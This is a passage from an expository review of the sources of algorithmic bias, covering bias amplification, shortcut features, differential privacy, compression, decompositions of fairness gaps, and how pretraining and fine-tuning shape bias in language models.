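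A model with perfect accuracy scores zero on bias amplification, even if the records it reproduces are biased. Wang and Russakovsky therefore warn against treating zero amplification as proof of fairness. In their COMPAS example, amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the gaps in false positive rates were large at all realistic thresholds. ProPublica's counts at a cut-off of 5 show a similar contrast. The share of black defendants COMPAS flagged was about 7 percentage points higher than the share rearrested, while for white defendants it was about 5 points lower. The amplification formula averages these differences to 0.06, whereas the gap in false positive rates is 0.21.

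### Shortcuts and model size

To find out when amplification occurs, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial bias that they could adjust. They took standard image collections, such as one of clothing and shoes, and randomly labelled half of the categories "positive" and the rest "negative". They then inverted some of the pictures, which doesn't change what a picture shows but is easy for a network to detect. At one setting, they would invert 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones.

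At that setting, a network that could detect only inversion would be right 80% of the time if it called every inverted picture negative. It would label none of the inverted pictures positive, although 20% of them are, so its amplification would be 0.2. A network that recognised the objects perfectly would have an amplification of zero on the same data. Inversion is a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to the label.

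Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the inversions were unrelated to the labels, but their networks consistently amplified a partial relation. The researchers then kept the data fixed and varied the network's depth (from 8 to 110 layers), width and regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). Amplification was lowest in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. They suggest that a small network has to rely on the easiest feature, while a large one can learn both kinds of feature and uses the group to become more confident.

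On the harder pictures, a regularisation strength of 0.00019 gave the best accuracy, but 0.00052 gave the least bias amplification. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore end up with some avoidable bias.

Amplification also depended on the length of training. Early in training, it was high if the group was easier to recognise than the object, but if the object was easier, the network's predictions were less biased than the data. All these results depend on an artificial marker, an inverted picture, which is easier to recognise than most social groups.

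Medical images provide more realistic shortcuts. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on the chest tubes visible in X-rays. Doctors insert these tubes as treatment, so such a model may miss patients who have not yet been treated. Other models predicted pneumonia from the markers of portable X-ray machines in intensive care. The paper notes that a model may use a feature like this even when a clinically relevant one predicts the disease better. In that case the data contain the information needed for a better model, but the learning process favors the easier feature.

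### One model for two groups

A model can also treat groups unequally because it is too simple to fit both. Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan from the borrower's debt, measured from the average. Each extra unit of debt adds 2 to the expected loss in group A but only 1 in group B. The groups are equally large and the records are accurate, but debt varies more in group A, with a variance of 2 compared with 1 in group B. If the model may use only one slope for everybody, least squares chooses

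$$w = \frac{2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{2 + 1} = \frac{5}{3}$$

The shared model's slope is closer to group A's because borrowers with extreme debts have the most influence on squared error, and more of them are in group A. The average squared error due to the wrong slope is $2 \times (1/3)^2 \approx 0.22$ for group A and $1 \times (2/3)^2 \approx 0.44$ for group B. Group B's error is twice as large even though the group is neither under-represented nor mislabelled. With enough data, separate models would reduce both errors to zero.

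Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They define amplification as a larger gap in test error between groups when the groups share one model than when each has its own. By this definition, which differs from Wang and Russakovsky's, they find that amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no shortcuts.

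Making the model larger does not always remove the bias. Some of the gaps their theory predicts persist however many parameters the model has, and a large model can amplify the gap if there are more features than training examples. They also find that there may be a best amount of regularisation or a best time to stop training. They checked the theory on synthetic data and on coloured pictures of digits. The theory covers linear models and a simplified neural network that is also linear, and they acknowledge that some mechanisms could differ in ordinary networks.

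### Where the errors fall when a network is private, compressed or stopped early

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, every training example contributes a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Gradients are usually large for examples that the network still gets wrong, which often include rare kinds of example.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise. Suppose 95 common examples have gradients of length 0.5, and five rare ones have gradients of length 10 that point the other way. Without a limit, the rare examples outweigh the common ones by 50 to 47.5. With a maximum length of 1, the common examples outweigh the rare ones by 47.5 to 5, so the network mostly stops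 learning from the rare ones. The noise also affects the rare examples more, because there are fewer of them to average it out.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. Their private gender classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. Hooker notes a similar loss for people who tweet in African-American English.

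Later research limits this result. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an improved method for privately fine-tuning large vision models that produced disparities no larger than those of non-private models with comparable accuracy. This suggests that lost accuracy, rather than privacy itself, causes much of the disparity. Adding privacy to a model may still widen the gap if it lowers accuracy. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) shows that a private model can perform equally well across languages, but not that ordinary training will produce such a model.

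After a network has learned from the data, developers can compress it by removing some of its connections (pruning) or storing its parameters less precisely (quantisation), for example so that it can run on a phone. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of examples. Pruning did the most harm on under-represented features.

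Overall accuracy can hide a large rise in errors for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the test set and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. A tester can find the affected cases without group labels by checking where the compressed and uncompressed models disagree. Both models learned from the same data, so their differences cannot come from the data alone.

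Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Developers often do this to prevent overfitting, but Hooker cites research showing that networks learn difficult and under-represented features later than common ones. A network stopped when its average performance is best may therefore not have learned the rare cases yet. However, Hall and colleagues found that their networks were sometimes least biased near the beginning of training, so training longer does not always help. It depends on whether the network learns the shortcut or the real feature first.

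### Confidence cut-offs and chance

Uncertainty bias, an entry in Hellström and colleagues' taxonomy, can arise from a difference in group size alone. Suppose a lender approves a type of applicant only if the 95% confidence interval for their repayment rate lies entirely above 80%. In group A, 850 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and in group B, 34 of 40 did. The rate is 85% in both groups, but the interval starts at about 83% for group A and 74% for group B, so the lender approves only group A. Group B would have needed 36 repayments out of 40, a rate of 90%, to qualify.

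Small groups are not always the ones a model is least certain about. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same training set and checked how often they agreed about each person. If $B_0$ models predict one outcome for a person and $B_1$ predict the other, and $B$ is the total, their agreement score is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

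If the 101 models split 51 to 50 on a person, the score is about 0.5, and if they all agree, it is 1. On the COMPAS data, the score was close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter of the people, so their result would have depended on which model a court used. About half had scores below 0.7, meaning at least 19 models disagreed with the majority on each of them.

The scores were almost identical for the racial groups in COMPAS. In an older census data set on income, however, the models disagreed more about men. Cooper and colleagues propose withholding a prediction when the models disagree too much, and doing so improved accuracy. On the census data, this rule would withhold more predictions for men. This resembles uncertainty bias, but sample size can't explain it, because men are the larger group in that data set.

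The same training data can produce models that differ in bias, because training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to predict whether a person in a photograph was young or had a big nose. The networks' ranking by accuracy was stable, but their rankings by bias amplification and by the gap in false positive rates changed from run to run, because these measures differed as much between runs as between networks. Yet 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed reported no error bars.

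This experiment partly supports LeCun. Changing the mix of groups in the training data affected amplification clearly more than chance would explain, but changing the type of network did not. With only five runs, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect of network type.

Cooper and colleagues go further and conclude that most of the standard data sets for testing fairness methods are close to fair after accounting for this arbitrariness. If so, some of the bias that earlier papers reported, and then claimed to remove, came from chance in a single training run. That bias still matters to the people affected. If a lender uses a single model that happens to be harsher on women, that model is biased, even if the next run would have produced one that was harsher on men.

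### Was the bias in the data all along?

A defender of the data explanation can reply that most of these mechanisms require some unevenness in the data. PULSE favoured dogs because dogs were the majority, privacy protections harm rare groups, and Hall and colleagues found no amplification when inversion was unrelated to the labels. If two groups were alike in every respect, a learner with no built-in preference between them could favour one only by chance.

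This is correct, but it doesn't follow that the model's bias was already in the data. In the example with two slopes, debt varies more in group A and predicts losses differently there. The data contain that difference but no gap in accuracy, which appears only when the lender uses a single slope for both groups. If every such difference counted as a data bias, accurate and representative data about any two groups that differ would be biased.

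LeCun's remedy of equal frequencies would not help in that case, because the groups are already the same size. If the lender fitted a separate slope for each group, the gap would disappear without any change to the data. The model would need group membership, or a good proxy for it, as an input.

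## Can the shares of data and learning be measured separately?

A lender whose model makes more mistakes for one group may want to know how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the learning process. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a gap in error rates into noise, estimation bias and variance. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide a gap in yes-or-no predictions into the part that already existed in the real outcome and the part the threshold adds. In both formulas the parts add up exactly to the gap, but they don't correspond neatly to "data" and "learning".

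### Noise, estimation bias and variance

In the earlier example, a group of applicants has the same recorded features, and 30% of them default. If the lender measures its model by squared error, the best possible prediction for these applicants is 0.3. This prediction is still wrong for every individual, because each of them either defaults (1) or repays (0), and its average squared error is $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$. This error is the noise, which no learning method can reduce, though recording more features might.

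In that example, the typical prediction over many training sets was 0.2. Suppose half of the models predict 0.1 and half predict 0.3. Estimation bias adds the squared distance between the typical prediction and the best one, which is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Variance adds the average squared distance between the individual models and the typical prediction, which is also 0.01. The expected error is therefore $0.21 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.23$.

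Chen and colleagues average these terms over everyone in a group. For groups 0 and 1, the expected gap is then

$$\bar\Gamma = \left|(\bar N_0 - \bar N_1) + (\bar B_0 - \bar B_1) + (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)\right|$$

where $\bar N$, $\bar B$ and $\bar V$ are a group's average noise, estimation bias and variance. Each difference suggests a different remedy.

| Groups differ in | Likely reason | Remedy |
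|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome less well for one group | Record more features |
| Estimation bias | The allowed functions fit one group less well | Use a more flexible model, or a different type |
| Variance | One group has few examples or more varied features, and the model is flexible | Collect more examples, especially from that group |

If the groups differ in noise, even the best possible predictor has unequal errors. Without new features, the lender can close the gap only by adding estimation bias or variance, for example by worsening predictions for the group that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues point out that most methods for enforcing fairness do this, which they consider hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice. They would rather spend money on better data first.

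The three differences can have opposite signs, so they are not shares in the ordinary sense. In this invented example, the total gap is only 0.02.

| | Noise | Estimation bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Group B | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| B minus A | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Variance contributes 0.05, or 250% of the gap. If the lender collected enough data to eliminate variance for both groups, the errors would be 0.21 for group A and 0.18 for group B, and the gap would reverse.

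### Incomes, intensive care and book reviews

A lender can estimate variance by resampling its training data and refitting the model. Noise and estimation bias are much harder to estimate, because nobody knows the best possible prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on larger and larger subsets of the data and fitted a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

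The first term shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The constant $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any remaining estimation bias.

They first used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model, a random forest, didn't use gender as a feature. Among people with high incomes, it missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men, though the margin of error for women was more than six points. Among everyone else, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women.

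As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimate that with unlimited data it would be about 4 percentage points. They estimate that the gap in false positive rates would be about 8 points, no smaller than the gap they measured, so more data of the same kind would narrow only the gap in false negative rates.

They also tried to estimate the noise directly. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares people with similar features, estimated it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. This suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict from the recorded features. But another standard method estimated men's noise at 0.1% to 4%, which is incompatible with the first estimate. Because the two methods disagree, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to noise.

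Comparing errors within occupations was more informative. Among executives and managers with high incomes, the model missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help.

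The second study used notes on 25,879 adult intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. About 71% of the patients were white and only about 3% were Hispanic, yet the model's error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients. It was highest for patients recorded as "Other". Group size alone therefore can't explain the differences. Base rates can't either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates.

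Among patients whose notes suggested cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups. The learning curves indicated that more patients would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history. That is reasonable if the remaining error is noise. But they used logistic regression, and the curves could also be flat because this type of model is too simple for some groups. In that case, the hospital could improve predictions without recording anything new.

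In the third study, a model predicted the rating in a book review from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves gave almost the same $\delta$ for both, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so noise did not seem to explain the gap. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of books by women until the two numbers were equal. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men. Adding text features reduced the errors but not the gap.

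This is good evidence that the gap came from too few examples. The values of $\delta$ are less convincing, since they imply that a review's words determine its rating almost exactly. Chen and colleagues showed how difficult it is to estimate noise by extending a learning curve, using a simulation in which they knew the true noise.

### What this split cannot show

Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of scope. If a model perfectly copies the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, its noise, estimation bias and variance are all zero for both sexes. There is then no gap for the formula to divide, even though the model refuses creditworthy women.

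The formula also describes a learning method averaged over many training sets, whereas the lender has one fitted model, which can differ greatly from that average. When Cooper and colleagues repeatedly trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A single model could easily have twice the average gap, or none. The decomposition explains the average of 2.1 points but not why a particular model's gap is larger or smaller.

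A more basic difficulty is that the terms mix the effects of data and learning. Variance is high when a group has few examples and the model is flexible enough to fit their random quirks. A flexible model might do well with more examples, and a simple one might do equally well with the same few, so attributing variance entirely to the data or entirely to the learning process would be arbitrary.

For yes-or-no predictions, even the noise term depends on the learning method. For the applicants of whom 30% default, the best prediction is "repay", which is wrong 30% of the time. If 90% of the models that a method produces predict "repay", the expected error is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 34\%$, which Chen and colleagues' formula divides into 24 points of noise and 10 of variance. If only 60% of a less stable method's models predict "repay", the expected error is 46%, which the formula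 divides into 6 points of noise and 40 of variance, although the applicants and their features are the same. The noise term shrinks because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by chance, and the formula subtracts these cases from the noise. Chen and colleagues write that noise cancels out when one compares two models, but by their own formula this holds only for squared error.

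Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, avoid some of these problems by comparing a model with an ideal one. For each permitted gap between groups, they estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach with unlimited data and computing power. Plotting this accuracy against the permitted gap gives a curve they call a frontier. They attribute the frontier's position to the data ("aleatoric" discrimination) and a real model's distance from it to choices made during development ("epistemic" discrimination).

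On the Adult and COMPAS data, the best existing fairness methods came close to the frontier. Wang and colleagues then deleted entries at random and replaced each one with the feature's most common value. They always deleted 10% of the entries for men or white defendants, but 10%, 50% or 70% of those for women or Black defendants. The frontier fell as they deleted more entries, so no learning method could have fully made up for the missing data.

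This experiment shows that damaged data can limit every learner. But Wang and colleagues trained and tested the fairness methods on the same full data sets to remove sampling error from the comparison. That also removes most of the variance that Chen and colleagues found important. The frontier is also calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. It measures the accuracy lost because of the data, not how many points of a given disparity the data caused.

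### How much a threshold can add

Plecko and Bareinboim give the example of a company whose managers had hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. The company trains a model to predict these decisions from gender alone. The best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women.

A gap of 2 percentage points has become a gap of 100. In percentage points, the split is

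$$100 = \underbrace{(51 - 49)}_{\text{already in the outcome}} + \underbrace{(100 - 51) - (0 - 49)}_{\text{added by the threshold}} = 2 + 98$$

For each person, Plecko and Bareinboim subtract the score from the thresholded prediction and call the result the margin complement. It is $1 - 0.51 = 0.49$ for a man and $0 - 0.49 = -0.49$ for a woman. The averages for men and women therefore differ by 0.98, which is the 98 points.

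The threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of wrong predictions, but it gains very little here. It predicts the managers' decisions correctly for 51% of applicants. If the company instead hired each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, it would match the managers' decisions 50.02% of the time, and the gap would stay at 2 points. The threshold therefore raises accuracy by about one point and widens the gap by 98 points.

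A threshold can also reduce a gap. If the managers had hired 47% of the women and 49% of the men, the same threshold would have rejected everybody, and its contribution would have been −2 points. The threshold therefore has no fixed effect that one could measure once and apply to other data.

### Direct, indirect and spurious pathways

The same total can have different causes, so Plecko and Bareinboim divide each part further by causal pathway. A direct effect runs from the protected attribute to the decision, as when a manager prefers men among equally qualified people. An indirect effect passes through something the attribute influences, such as education. A spurious effect comes from a background factor that is associated with the attribute but not caused by it. For example, the men who apply might happen to be older, and the company might prefer older applicants.

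To illustrate indirect effects, they add a doctorate to the hiring example. Suppose (with invented figures) that 50% of the women and 60% of the men have one. A woman without a doctorate has a 10% chance of being hired. A doctorate adds 50 percentage points, and being a man adds 5. Managers then hire 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Half of the 10-point gap is the direct effect of being a man, and the other half is indirect, because more men have doctorates.

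With a threshold of 0.5, the model selects everyone with a doctorate and nobody else.

| Pathway | Gap in past hiring | Added by the threshold | Gap in the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Indirect, through the doctorate | 5 | +5 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The threshold removed the preference for men among equally qualified applicants and doubled the effect of the doctorate. Someone who compared only the totals would miss both changes and conclude that the threshold had no effect. Whether these changes are an improvement depends on which pathways a company may rely on, a question that Plecko and Bareinboim connect to the legal idea of business necessity.

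They applied the method to a later collection of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital. In their scenario, doctors want to reserve the most acute unit for the half of patients most likely to die or to stay longer than ten days. The direct effect of race gave African-American patients a lower chance of a place than white patients, and the threshold made this effect larger. The indirect and spurious effects, through factors such as diagnosis, age and chronic illness, favoured African-American patients. Much of the threshold's contribution to the direct effect came from a small minority of patients, presumably those near the cut-off.

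In the COMPAS analysis, race had no statistically significant direct effect on whether defendants reoffended, but it did have a significant direct effect on Northpointe's score. The indirect effect, through factors such as prior offences, was smaller for the score than for reoffending, and the spurious effect was about the same for both. Converting the score into a yes-or-no prediction at a 50% threshold contributed noticeably to the disparity along all three pathways. This supports the suspicion that some of the disparity in COMPAS comes from the threshold, although the significant direct effect on the score shows that the threshold is not the only source.

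These results depend on a causal diagram that nobody can fully check against the data. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the outcome and either the protected attribute or the listed features. If African-American and white patients differed in some aspect of their illness that the hospital did not record, the method could count that difference as a direct effect of race.

The split into outcome and threshold also assumes an optimal score, one that equals the true probability for every combination of features. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that each pathway contributes exactly as much to such a score as to the outcome. But an optimal score has no estimation bias, no variance and no shortcuts, so the assumption removes almost everything that could go wrong in learning and leaves only the threshold. Plecko and Bareinboim attribute the threshold's contribution to the "optimization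 procedure", but a lender that sets its threshold by the cost of a bad loan is making a business decision after training.

The part that comes from the outcome also combines different causes. In the hiring example, the outcome is the managers' decision, so the 2 points could reflect prejudice, a real difference in qualifications, or both. In the COMPAS data, the outcome is a recorded rearrest, so the method counts any unevenness in policing as part of the real world.

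### When data and learning interact

A better formula could fix some of these problems, but another problem would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited training runs. Suppose a researcher has a clean and a biased version of a data set, and two learning methods. She trains a model with each of the four combinations and measures the disparity between two groups in percentage points. The figures are invented.

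| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2 | 2 |
| Biased data | 4 | 14 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right raises the disparity by 12 points, from 2 to 14. If she changes the data first, the disparity rises to 4, and changing the learner then raises it to 14, so the data seem to account for 2 points and the learner for 10. If she changes the learner first, the disparity stays at 2 until she changes the data, which then seem to account for all 12 points. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree because the bias in the data raises the disparity much more with the second learner than with the first.

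She could report three numbers: the data alone add 2 points, the learner alone adds none, and the combination adds another 10. This is accurate, but it leaves open how much of the 10 is due to the data.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each one's contribution over the two orders. It assigns 7 points to the data and 5 to the learner, which add up to the full 12. To get these shares, the rule splits the 10 points of interaction equally, and nothing about the models makes an equal split more correct than any other.

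A third approach starts from the worst combination and measures how much bias each change would remove. Clean data would remove 12 points, and the first learner would remove 10. Each figure is useful by itself, but they sum to 22 points, while the total increase is 12. The data's contribution is 2, 7 or 12 points, depending on the comparison. All the methods would agree if the effects of the data and the learner simply added up.

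In real experiments, the shares of data and learning often can't simply be added, because the effect of the method depends on the data. In Jalal and colleagues' test with cats and dogs, PULSE turned cats into dogs more often than posterior sampling did when the generator was trained mostly on dogs, but less often when it was trained mostly on cats.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, tested interactions on a much larger scale. They predicted who has public health insurance in the United States and varied nine design choices, such as which features to leave out, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off. This gave 61,440 combinations. They measured how far each model was from equalized odds between racial groups, from 0 (equal) to 1, and the results covered the whole range.

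They then calculated how much of the variation each choice explained, alone or together with others. The method of dividing the data into training and test sets explained 37.5%, and the cut-off explained 8.1%. Their interaction explained another 31.3%. Of the ten most important effects, eight were interactions, though seven of those explained less than 1% each. A cut-off that singled out 10% of people gave the least fair models under one method of dividing the data and the fairest, on average, under all the others.

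The division into training and test sets mattered surprisingly much, probably because the measure used the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up only about 0.01% of the data. Moving a few people between the sets could change the result. Simson and colleagues also evaluated each finished model in 28 ways, for example by combining all minorities into one group or testing only people from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the lowest and highest results were at least 0.9 apart. A researcher therefore has to decide how to measure a disparity before dividing it into shares, because a different measure may give a different total.

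Filling in even a small table requires training a model for every combination. *Position* (2026) argues that no theory yet predicts how a given change to the training data will change a model's behaviour, so attempts to reduce bias remain trial and error.

### Attributing a disparity to features, examples or stages

Recent methods mostly address narrower questions. Some use the Shapley value to divide a disparity among features. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, found that age, working hours and marital status generate gender unfairness in a model of the census income data. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to decide which parts of the training data to change. Such results show which inputs contribute to the disparity, but not whether a feature matters because someone recorded it badly, because it reflects a real difference, or because the learner relies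 on it too much.

Other methods trace a disparity to individual training examples. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one example were missing. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each example's estimated influence on everyone in each group and reweights the examples to reduce the disparity. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) instead generates alternative training sets to show how biased labels affect the prediction for one person.

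Interactions between training examples also cause errors here. If two examples are nearly identical, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes a lot. Adding up their separate influences would then give almost zero. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies that found such errors and corrects for them by adding a term for each pair of examples.

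Attribution methods can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning (training by reward), so that its cause was known. A crude method that ranked training steps only by how much they would change the model, regardless of the behaviour, found the responsible steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three runs, it did at least as well as the best method designed to find those steps. Anyone who traces a disparity between groups to training examples could use the same check, although the behaviour in this study was not such a disparity.

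Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, attribute a model's behaviour to whole stages of training by estimating how the final model would behave if training had skipped each stage. Retraining without each stage would measure this directly but take a lot of computation, so they record how each training step changed the model, estimate how later steps carried that change forward, and add up the estimates for all the steps in a stage.

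In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to recognise blonde people in photographs where hair colour is correlated with gender. They divided the training into ten stages and identified those that most strengthened the model's reliance on gender. When they retrained the model without the top two, its predictions matched gender less closely. When they instead left out the stage that had most weakened this reliance, the match was closer. A similar test on comments that mention race, gender or religion also gave the results they expected.

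In a separate three-stage experiment, they compared the estimates with the results of actually skipping each stage. On the photographs, the correlation was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. On the comments, it was between 0.86 and 0.98. They also prove that the possible error can grow exponentially with the number of steps that follow a stage, which makes early stages the hardest to judge.

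This method still doesn't separate data from learning. A stage combines training examples with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value partway through training, the estimated effects of the later steps shrank. A stage with a high score may therefore contain unusually biased examples, or ordinary ones that the model learned from at a higher rate.

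## Does the distinction hold for large pretrained models?

The lender in the earlier examples collected one data set, trained one model on it and used that model for one task. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, goes through more stages. Its developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes the network by training it further on a smaller data set, often of instructions with suitable answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is best, and the network learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. Finally, someone writes a prompt. A lender could paste a loan application into the prompt and ask for a recommendation without training anything.

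In the 2020 scheme, someone decides what to predict before collecting any data, and a skewed choice is a specification bias. A lender that uses a language model makes this choice last, when it writes the prompt. If the lender asks which applicants are "reliable" without defining the word, the answer will depend on what the model has learned to associate with reliability.

### When one model is the starting point for the next

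The 2020 taxonomy's category of inherited bias already covers some bias that passes from one model to another. Besides the smile detector, Hellström and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns from text to represent words. In embeddings trained on Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". A second model that uses these embeddings as input can inherit the stereotype.

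Fine-tuning doesn't quite fit under inherited bias, which covers only biased inputs. The pretrained network supplies no inputs, but fine-tuning starts from its parameters. The data and the loss in the minimisation formula are those of the fine-tuning stage, and the starting point influences which function in $\Omega$ the search finds. The older model's bias therefore works like an inductive bias during fine-tuning, though it may have come from the pretraining text, which is data. Whether a bias comes from data or from learning can thus depend on whether one considers only fine-tuning or the whole training history.

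### Pretraining against fine-tuning

If bias passed straight from a pretrained model to everything built on it, changing the pretrained model's bias should change the bias after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In their first task, the model had to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, which covered 28 occupations and had the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" and "he" with each occupation. Afterwards, they compared how often it recognised the occupation in biographies that had used "she" and in those that had used "he".

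They then altered the pretrained model by adding random noise to it or applying a debiasing algorithm. In another version, they skipped pretraining and started from random parameters. The bias after fine-tuning hardly changed. Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original. However strongly they applied the debiasing algorithm, the final model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

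The ratio between the two recognition rates varied mostly with the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias, about what the debiasing algorithm achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

In the second task, pretraining mattered more. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The model wrongly flagged harmless comments more often if they mentioned certain groups, for example with the word "gay". The researchers then removed every mention of such groups from the fine-tuning data. With the pretrained model, the new pattern of bias still correlated at 0.93 with the old one. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, though leaving in even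 a few mentions brought the bias back.

In this task, pretraining and fine-tuning could each produce much of the bias without the other, so removing only one source left much of the bias in place. This is a real example of the interaction that makes it impossible to assign each source a fixed share of the bias. The comparison is imperfect because the model without pretraining was also much less accurate (67% instead of 94%).

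In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) concluded that pretraining matters more than finetuning. They studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement), including anchoring. To test for anchoring, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, and in a second version first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

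The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. They fine-tuned both models on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. Each fine-tuned model has a list of 32 scores, so the distance between two models can be calculated from their lists.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
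|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, but the groups still overlapped a great deal. The silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.10 when models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.03 when they were grouped by instruction data.

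Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one of the two tests for it, the standard fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 (OLMo) and +0.50 (T5). After the swap, most models were still biased in the same direction as the standard version of the same pretrained model. Before any fine-tuning, the scores were 0.04 and −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. Testing only the pretrained models would therefore have revealed no belief bias, even though the pretrained model largely determined the direction of the later bias. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that fine-tuning brings to the surface. They infer this latent bias from the later behaviour rather than observing it directly.

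The experiment also cannot separate the effect of data from that of learning within pretraining, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. The researchers fine-tuned the models with a method that trains only a small add-on, which could make fine-tuning look weaker than it is. However, they found the same grouping among versions of Llama2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned in full.

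The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on data for the same task in which they measured bias, so the model could learn the skew directly from those data. The instruction sets in the later study cover a wide range of requests, and probably few of their examples concern anchoring or belief bias. It seems plausible that a model's bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data when those data are relevant to the behaviour being measured, and mainly from pretraining otherwise.

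### A bias that passes through strings of numbers

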